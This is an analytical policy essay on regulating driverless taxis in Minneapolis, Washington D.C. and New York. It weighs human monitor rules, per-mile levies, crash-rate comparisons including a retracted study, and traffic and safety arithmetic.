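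Keeping the taxis out would mean more injuries. If their trips and empty miles were like those in California, 200 taxis would drive about 8 million miles a year. Going by Waymo's record elsewhere, they would have about 24 fewer injury crashes than human drivers over that distance, including one or two fewer serious ones. A council could reasonably decide that 310 full-time jobs matter more, especially as many of the drivers are poor and have few other options. But that trade-off would be hard to debate when the rule's stated purpose includes making rides safer.

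The two purposes also call for different rules. If monitors are there for safety, the city should drop the requirement once the cars have a good local safety record. If they are there to protect incomes, a good record is no reason to drop it, because the drivers still need the money.

Wonsley defended the ordinance as a basic protection while the city worked out fuller rules. Its October 2027 start date would give the council time to change it. But if Waymo had launched earlier, the city would have had no monitors until that date, which is odd for a safety measure.

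### What a monitor could prevent

A monitor is least useful in sudden emergencies, because people who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop paying attention. Waymo's low crash rate comes from cars with nobody at the wheel. Phoenix Stremski, a speaker at the Minneapolis hearing, said that her Tesla had tried to drive her into a 15-foot ditch near roadworks and she had to take over. Her car had driver assistance, so her experience is weak evidence about driverless taxis.

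Wonsley's own examples make a better case for monitors. She cited Waymo cars that had caused traffic jams, got in the way of emergency crews and passed stopped school buses. These failures often last many seconds or minutes, so even a bored monitor might notice them. Someone in the driver's seat could move a stalled taxi when a firefighter told them to, without waiting for a remote assistant. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, monitors could have driven the stopped cars out of the road.

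Paying someone to sit in every taxi all day is an expensive way to deal with these rare events. Companies could instead train emergency crews to move the cars themselves, or keep more staff nearby. Cities could also fine a company for each blocked crew, which would give it a reason to find the cheapest solution.

Winter is a stronger reason for a temporary monitor. Waymo's published record comes mostly from places with little snow, and the company was testing in Minneapolis partly to see how its cars handled snow. A city could require a monitor for the first winter or two and then review the results. A bill in Washington, D.C., would similarly have required a company to test there for at least 180 days and 250,000 miles before applying to carry passengers commercially. Human drivers would have only about one police-reportable crash in that distance, at the rate IIHS found in four other cities,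 so a test of this size can expose obvious trouble with local roads but cannot show that the cars are safer than people.

### A levy instead of a monitor

The Washington bill also offered drivers more direct help. The D.C. Council's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026) would have charged companies 15 cents for every mile their taxis drove. According to JGL Law, a local law firm, half the money would have gone to public transport and half to helping taxi and ride-hailing drivers move to other work. The bill would also have required the city to publish a study of the effect on drivers and limited each company to 200 cars until 2028.

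The next table compares this levy with a monitor for a fleet of 200 taxis. It uses the earlier assumptions, including 6.2 miles of driving per ride (3.4 with a passenger and 2.8 empty), and assumes that higher costs don't reduce the number of rides.

| | Monitor at $16 an hour | Levy of 15 cents a mile | Levy of $1.29 a mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per ride | $8.00 | $0.93 | $8.00 |
| Total per week | $200,000 | $23,000 | $200,000 |
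| Who receives it | Monitors | Half drivers, half public transport | Whomever the city chooses |

Washington's levy would cost the company about a ninth as much as a monitor, so the taxis could still operate. But the half of the levy meant for drivers would come to about $1,900 a year for each full-time job replaced, which might pay for a short training course but would not replace an income. The bill's permit fees, $6 million for a company's first three years, would raise more than the levy on a fleet of this size, and they could also help drivers if the city spent them that way.

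A city willing to impose the cost of a monitor could instead collect the same sum as a levy and pay it to displaced drivers, who could then use their time as they liked (last column). Few companies would operate there at that cost either, but the comparison shows how expensive a monitor is for what the job achieves.

Retraining may not lead to better work for a 60-year-old driver who speaks limited English, and many people drive for Uber because they can choose their hours. A slowly rising cap on driverless cars may help these drivers more. If a city has 5,000 drivers and a fifth of them quit in a normal year, 1,000 leave, which is more than the 830 part-time drivers a fleet of 200 driverless cars would replace. The city could therefore add the first fleet without pushing anyone out, though new drivers would find fewer openings.

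The Washington bill drew criticism from both sides. The law firm Sidley warned in *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the fees and restrictions might make it hard for companies to start a service. In November Charles Allen, the bill's lead sponsor, tried to win over labour with a revised version. It would have given ride-hailing drivers and contractors who repair the taxis the right to organise and bargain collectively (Rogers, 2026, *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). It would also have let the city limit remote operators' hours and the number of cars each could oversee. The bill failed in committee on 12 November (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) describes a debate over job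 losses and public safety much like the one in Minneapolis.

### Passengers who cannot drive

Salisbury told the Minneapolis council that poor transport keeps disabled people out of jobs, and that he might choose a driverless car if he could. He had heard from other blind residents, especially those with service animals, that they too struggled to get rides. A driverless taxi could help these riders because it has no driver who can refuse a guide dog. Older people could also gain, since elderly households in the Sacramento chauffeur experiment more than doubled their car use when someone else drove.

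A monitored taxi would keep much of this benefit, because the company, not the monitor, would decide which rides to accept. The extra $8 would matter more to a disabled passenger on a low income, and if the rule kept Waymo out of Minneapolis, disabled passengers there could not use the service at all.

But some passengers need the help a driver gives. A driver can guide a blind passenger to the right car, carry shopping to the door, or fold a wheelchair and put it in the boot. A driverless car is no use to someone who cannot get in without help. A monitor could give this help if the job included it, and that would be a better reason to have one than watching the road. The revised Washington bill instead set a deadline for taxis that wheelchair users could board.

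*Connected and Autonomous Vehicles Policy Position*, from the Minnesota cycling group BikeMN, takes seriously the testimony that human drivers discriminate, but also warns that disabled people would lose out if public services such as buses and paratransit (door-to-door transport for disabled people) shrank. A blind passenger who can afford taxis may benefit while one who depends on the bus does not. Spending levy money on public transport would guard against this better than a monitor would.

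### Blocked emergency crews and the dispute over who decides

Local emergency crews deal with stalled taxis, but many cities cannot regulate the cars. In mid-September 2026, for example, soon after Waymo opened in San Diego, the city council called for more safeguards because driverless taxis had made news for impeding crews during emergencies, according to *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026). California's state agencies license the taxis, so the council could ask for safeguards but not impose them. A Los Angeles council committee had already recommended backing bills that would give cities more say over whether the taxis could operate.

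Texas goes further and bars cities from regulating driverless cars. A City of Austin presentation explains that the state has been able to issue, suspend and cancel permits since September 2025. Companies must give the state a plan explaining to emergency crews how to reach company staff, tow a car, and tell whether the computer is driving. Such plans are useful only if staff answer the phone quickly, which Baidu's did not do in Wuhan. Washington's bill would have added local details that a statewide plan might miss, such as official motorcades and public demonstrations.

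One of Minnesota's failed bills would have allowed driverless cars and stopped cities from regulating them. The free-market Reason Foundation's *Minnesota House File 3513 strikes an appropriate balance on autonomous vehicle regulation* supported a single statewide policy. Minneapolis objected in a letter to legislators. Huser (2026), who handles the city's relations with the state, argued that driverless taxi networks resemble existing taxi companies and need similar local licensing.

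A state is better placed than two city councils to judge crash data, and the software's safety doesn't change at the border between Minneapolis and St. Paul. But kerb space, the number of taxis downtown and access for fire engines vary from street to street, which is a reason for cities to regulate them. A state could license the driving and let cities license the taxi business, as long as a city could not use its licence to impose a ban. The monitor requirement doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is a rule about driving that the council wanted partly for the sake of the local economy.

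Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* reported in May 2026 that groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, had helped block state bills favourable to the industry. Such bills had stalled that year in at least eight states, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland, and a federal bill had not passed Congress either. The unions cited job losses, road safety and local control.

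Local control seems to be the least firm of these commitments. Axios' *Debate over driverless cars heats up at Minnesota's Capitol* (2026) reports that Minnesota's unions backed a bill to require a human driver statewide for the time being, against a rival bill from Waymo and other companies. KAXE's *Self-driving car regulations stall in Minnesota House committee* (2026) reports that the union bill, which would also have set up a board to study the effect on workers, stalled in March. In states that already allow the cars, such as California, unions would have to get a new law passed, which is much harder than stopping one.

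## New York's 2026 dispute over driverless taxis

New York is one of the states where bills favourable to driverless taxis stalled in 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing them but withdrew the plan in February, before legislators had debated it. The argument turned to safety in July, when researchers reported that Waymo's cars had a higher rate of serious crashes per mile than New York City's taxi and Uber drivers. They had used mismatched figures, and their corrected results favour Waymo by a wide margin, but the law has not changed.

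### From the test to the lapsed permit

New York law requires drivers to keep "at least one hand on the wheel", according to Manhattan Institute's *Four Bad Arguments Against Waymo*, so a car with nobody at the wheel can't legally drive anywhere in the state. City rules also prohibit driverless taxis, according to Streetsblog NYC's *What could possibly go wrong?* (2025).

In August 2025 the city and the state let Waymo test eight cars, each with a trained specialist behind the wheel and no passengers. The company drove thousands of miles under computer control, sent the city's transport department ten reports and met its officials more than 20 times, according to *Are Tesla’s Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* (Khalifeh, 2026). Nobody reported a crash. That is weak evidence of safety, because New York's taxi and Uber drivers have only about two injury crashes per million miles, which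 is about a 2 per cent chance of one in 10,000 miles.

Hochul's budget proposal of January 2026 would have let towns and cities outside New York City choose to host driverless taxis. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles would have set the conditions, and each company would have paid a $1 million fee. She withdrew the proposal on 19 February. Her spokesperson said that "the support was not there" (Kachwala, 2026, *New York Governor Hochul Pulls Robotaxi Expansion Proposal*). A political strategist quoted in Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026) thought it almost unprecedented for a governor to drop her own initiative so early in the budget process.

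Waymo's testing permits expired on 31 March. Mayor Zohran Mamdani showed no eagerness to revive the test, according to Zipper's *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (2026). By late September no company had approval to run a driverless service anywhere in the state, according to Jefferson's *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (2026). Legislators had introduced opposing bills. One, from Assembly Member Karines Reyes and Senator Luis Sepulveda, would ban driverless taxis. The other would legalise driverless cars across the state and let New York City set its own rules for taxis, according to Open Plans' *Robotaxis in NYC*.

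Meanwhile, Tesla's Cybercabs appeared in Manhattan and Brooklyn without a permit. Tesla didn't need one because the cars had steering wheels and a person in the driver's seat, and the city's transport department classed them as Level 2 driver assistance. Officials learned of the cars by spotting them on the street. The permit rule therefore depends on what a company says its system can do. Waymo had to file reports on cars with a specialist at the wheel, while Tesla could test driver assistance on the same streets without telling the city, even though a supervisor's attention can lapse in either kind of car.

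### Who lobbied

Labour unions, street-safety campaigners and the Independent Drivers Guild opposed Hochul's plan. The Guild, which represents ride-hailing drivers and receives funding from Uber, also backs a ban. In *New York City has defeated Waymo*, Popa (2026) names Mayor Mamdani, the taxi lobby and the unions as the main obstacles in the city. Mamdani has close ties to the drivers and joined taxi workers on a hunger strike in 2021. About 180,000 people in the city hold licences to drive taxis and other hired cars. Hochul's plan would not have let driverless taxis into the city, but the Guild probably saw it as a first step. Waymo had been open about wanting to operate in all five boroughs.

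The other side included Waymo, some business groups, advocates for disabled people and Senator Jeremy Cooney, who chairs the state Senate's transport committee. The Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby group, also criticised the withdrawal. Google and Uber help fund it, so Uber's money supports groups on both sides of the dispute.

Waymo spent $1.1 million on lobbying in New York State in the first half of 2026, according to *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026). Uber reported $10.3 million, most of it for a largely successful campaign to change car insurance law. The difference in spending may not explain why Uber won and Waymo lost, because Uber was fighting over a different bill and there is no figure for what the opponents of driverless taxis spent.

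Waymo has since tried to build wider support. In September it funded a new group, A Better Road Forward, whose advisers include Christine Quinn, a former speaker of the city council, and Mark Schroeder, who ran the Department of Motor Vehicles. Schroeder told Jefferson that he knew how to talk to unions because all 3,000 of his employees there had belonged to one.

Much of the distrust goes back to Uber, which entered the city in the early 2010s by registering its cars under an existing licence for hired cars. In 2015 the city council considered limiting their number. Uber added a feature to its app that warned customers of 25-minute waits if the limit passed, and the council did not adopt the limit. The number of Ubers grew to more than 80,000. People who remember this concluded that the city should write the rules before a company has many loyal customers.

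### The comparison with professional drivers

In July 2026 a transport research programme at Hunter College published a study of driverless taxis with Open Plans. Sam Schwartz, a former city traffic commissioner and taxi driver, founded the programme. Open Plans campaigns for less driving in New York and shares a parent company with Streetsblog. Its *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* summarises the study's original version.

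The researchers objected that Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in general. A driverless taxi would mostly replace trips by taxi, Uber and Lyft drivers, so it ought to be safer than those drivers. The researchers said that New York's professional drivers were 14 times safer than the city's average driver.

On all crashes that injured someone, Waymo still did much better than the professionals, with 0.71 per million miles against 2.15. The result reversed only for crashes that killed or seriously injured someone:

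- Waymo, nationwide since 2020: 3 crashes in 220 million miles, or 0.014 per million
- New York's hired cars, 2025: 16 crashes in 1.75 billion miles, or 0.009 per million

This is the source of the claim that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times that of professional drivers, which rests on three Waymo crashes. With one crash fewer, the rates would have been equal. The researchers' 95 per cent confidence intervals overlapped, and they acknowledged that the data could not rule out a comparable rate. One of the three crashes was the San Francisco pile-up of January 2025, in which an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light. The driver who caused it was doing 98 mph, according to *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026). It was fair to include that crash, since the New York figures also count crashes in which a hired car was merely involved, but it shows that three crashes can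 reveal little about how a car drives.

### Why the researchers retracted the claim

The figure of 16 was the more serious problem. Before the retraction, City Journal, a magazine that supports driverless taxis, pointed out that the study had used two definitions of a serious injury. For all vehicles in the city, the researchers applied a formula to police records that included concussions, fractures and bad cuts. For hired cars, they used the taxi regulator's count of "critical" injuries, those that threaten life or are likely to cause lasting disability.

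| | Fatal crashes | Crashes with a death or serious injury | Serious or fatal crashes per fatal crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles in New York City | 252 | 3,188 | 12.7 |
| Taxis, Ubers and other hired cars | 15 | 16 | 1.1 |

Taken literally, the second row means that professional drivers almost never seriously injure anyone without also killing someone. If their crashes followed the citywide pattern, they would have had about 190 serious or fatal crashes, or 0.11 per million miles, instead of 16. Waymo's rate would then be 87 per cent lower than theirs instead of 1.5 times as high. Even the top of the confidence interval for Waymo's rate would be about 63 per cent lower.

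After Waymo also pointed out flaws, the researchers retracted the safety comparison. They cited discrepancies in the city's data and definitions, according to an editor's note in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026). The revised comparison, released a few weeks after the first, found that Waymo had 62 per cent fewer injury crashes than New York's hired cars and 87 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The 87 per cent figure matches the one implied by City Journal's estimate.

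These reductions are still large, but smaller than the 82 and 95 per cent that Waymo reports against its own benchmark. The difference can't be attributed to drivers' professional skill, because the two comparisons use different cities and different records. New York's low speed limits reduce injuries, which should make its drivers' injury rates harder to beat. But Waymo has no driverless miles in the city, where a fleet would face snow, dense traffic and pedestrians who cross anywhere, and nobody knows how much of its advantage would remain.

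The mismatch also weakens the claim that professionals are much safer than other drivers. Uber and Lyft drivers had slightly more injury crashes per mile, a measure for which the study had far more data, than the city's drivers in general, and yellow taxis had more still. The comparison may be unfair to professionals, who have stricter duties to report crashes. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, the summary of the study, still describes professionals as safer than everyday drivers, while calling Waymo's early record "encouraging".

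The principle behind the comparison is sound despite the error. A driverless taxi should be compared with whatever it replaces, which is an Uber driver for some trips and a private driver for others. The researchers want the city to license companies only after they have compared their taxis with professional drivers. The rule would be useful if the city first published crash figures for both groups using one definition of a serious injury.

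The original claim that driverless taxis would cause more serious crashes than professional drivers had already spread by the time it was withdrawn. The Transport Workers Union had repeated it to members in a newsletter, *Coast to Coast Waymo Woes*.

Schwartz has softened his position. In *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026), he said that he had felt "completely safe" on about a dozen Waymo rides in San Francisco, and that the cars had never exceeded the speed limit. He expects them eventually to be clearly safer than professional drivers. His remaining worry is whether ten companies competing for New York's passengers would all behave as well. The study used only Waymo's record, so it doesn't show whether they would.

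### What 2,000 taxis would add to traffic

The researchers did not retract their traffic estimates, which came from separate data. They calculated that a Waymo in California drives 1.71 miles for every mile with a passenger, while an Uber or Lyft in New York drives 1.49. If 2,000 driverless taxis arrived and nobody made fewer trips in other cars, they would add 293,800 miles of traffic a day. That is about 6 per cent of the roughly 4.8 million miles a day that New York's hired cars drove in 2025.

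Scarce parking could add to the empty mileage. In California, Waymo's cars spend about 58 per cent of their waiting time parked, according to the study, and New York has far less free space at the kerb. The researchers estimated that each percentage-point drop in parked time would raise empty mileage by 1.5 per cent. Streetsblog NYC reports their estimate that the taxis would drive about 62,000 more miles a day if they could park only 25 per cent of the time.

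Both estimates depend on what the passengers would otherwise have done. The next table keeps the fleet and passengers the same, at about 172,000 passenger-carrying miles a day, and changes only what the passengers would have used instead. The figure for yellow taxis uses the study's finding that they drive 2.43 miles for each mile with a passenger. The row for private cars assumes no empty driving.

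| Without the driverless taxis, passengers would have | Extra miles a day, parking as in California | Extra miles a day, parked 25% of waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Taken public transport, walked or stayed at home | 293,800 | 356,000 |
| Driven their own cars | 122,000 | 184,000 |
| Taken an Uber or Lyft | 38,000 | 100,000 |
| Taken a yellow taxi | −124,000 | −62,000 |

The researchers also reported a case in which driverless taxis replace Uber and Lyft trips. The added traffic is then only about an eighth of the headline figure, and scarce parking has a larger effect than the taxis themselves. If the passengers came from yellow taxis, traffic would fall.

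City Journal also objects to applying California's rate of empty miles to New York. Taxis run empty less often where customers are close together, and Manhattan is one of the densest ride-hailing markets in the world. Uber and Lyft cars are empty for about 33 per cent of their miles in New York, while estimates for other places exceed 40 per cent. Their drivers also face the city's shortage of parking. A large driverless fleet in New York might therefore run empty about as often as Uber does, which would remove most of the 38,000 extra miles.

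Waymo's own reply is less convincing. Its spokesman said that empty driving in California was decreasing, but by Abdelhalim's count the empty share of Waymo's miles had stopped falling by mid-2025. The spokesman also said that Waymo would be only a small part of New York's hired cars. That is a good reason to expect a modest effect at first, but a weaker reassurance about later years, given how quickly Uber grew in the city.

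The remedies proposed in the dispute overlap, and all include some form of charge. Open Plans wants fees, more places to pick up and drop off passengers, and possibly limits on driverless taxis in dense areas with good public transport. Schwartz and Kelly McGuinness, who directs his research programme, propose a charge for each minute on the road. The Manhattan Institute's article recommends pilots, road pricing and gradual licensing, and suggests spending some of the fees on retraining drivers. New York already charges cars to enter the busiest part of Manhattan, so it is better prepared to price driverless taxis than most American cities. The main disagreement is whether to settle the rules before any further testing or to use tests to write them.

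### Riders drawn from the subway

In an article for Streetsblog NYC, Schwartz and McGuinness argue that driverless taxis could lead to more deaths even if they are much safer than ordinary cars, because public transport is safer still. They assume that driverless cars would cut deaths by 90 per cent, to about 65 per 100 billion passenger miles, compared with about 30 for public transport. Their figures imply a rate of about 650 for ordinary cars.

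A rider who leaves the subway for a driverless taxi therefore runs about twice the risk. A rider who leaves an ordinary car cuts their risk by nine-tenths. The total depends on how many do each. If *p* is the share of passenger miles that come from public transport, and the rest come from ordinary cars, then for every 100 billion passenger miles

change in deaths = 65 − [30*p* + 650(1 − *p*)] = 620*p* − 585

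This is positive only if *p* is more than 585/620, or about 94 per cent. If half the riders came from public transport and half from cars, deaths would fall from 340 to 65. Schwartz and McGuinness are right about each rider who leaves the subway, but total deaths would rise only if almost all the riders came from public transport.

The threshold is lower under less favourable assumptions. Waymo's cars carry about half as many people per mile as a private car once their empty miles are counted, so a 90 per cent cut in deaths per vehicle mile becomes about an 80 per cent cut per passenger mile. The reduction in deaths is also an assumption, because Waymo has had too few fatal crashes to establish any percentage.

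| Cut in deaths per vehicle mile | Share from public transport at which deaths start to rise | The same, counting Waymo's empty miles |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 84% |
| 80% | 84% | 63% |
| 50% | 52% | 0% |

In the last case, driverless taxis would be no safer per passenger than private cars, so every rider they took from public transport would add to expected deaths.

The formula also leaves out people who would otherwise have walked or stayed at home. Their trips add risk without replacing any from another vehicle. On Schwartz and McGuinness's figures, though, deaths wouldn't rise if at least a tenth of the travel replaced car journeys, or a fifth once empty miles are counted. Nobody has measured what New York's riders would be switching from. Before the pandemic, up to half of Uber and Lyft's customers elsewhere were switching from a car or another taxi. The share might be smaller in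 New York, where relatively few people drive, but it would probably exceed a fifth.

More importantly, the calculation leaves out the people who stay on public transport. Service cuts could push some of them into ordinary cars, where the risk is ten times that assumed for driverless cars. It also counts only deaths, so a city could save lives and still end up with slower travel and less money for the subway. On the other side, the Manhattan Institute's article argues that a transport system should serve people's lives, not maximise subway ridership, and that some riders need door-to-door travel.

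David Zipper draws a different conclusion from the city's safety record. New York had 205 traffic deaths in 2025, the fewest since 1910, without any driverless taxis. In Streetsblog NYC's *A Solution, But To What Problem?* (2026), he says that a company whose main aim was to save lives would start in rural areas, which have many single-car crashes and little public transport. The study supports him on the city, since hired cars were involved in 15 of the 252 fatal crashes it counted. Replacing all hired cars with perfect ones would have prevented at most about 6 per cent of those crashes, unless the taxis also drew people out of private cars.

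Zipper's argument is weaker against Hochul's plan, which would have allowed driverless taxis only outside New York City. Kevin Schwab of CenterState CEO, a business group in central New York, told Streetsblog Empire State that people there live too far apart for the kind of public transport the city has, and that a service like Waymo could fill some of the gaps. In those places, most taxi passengers would otherwise go by car, and the taxis wouldn't take riders from the subway.
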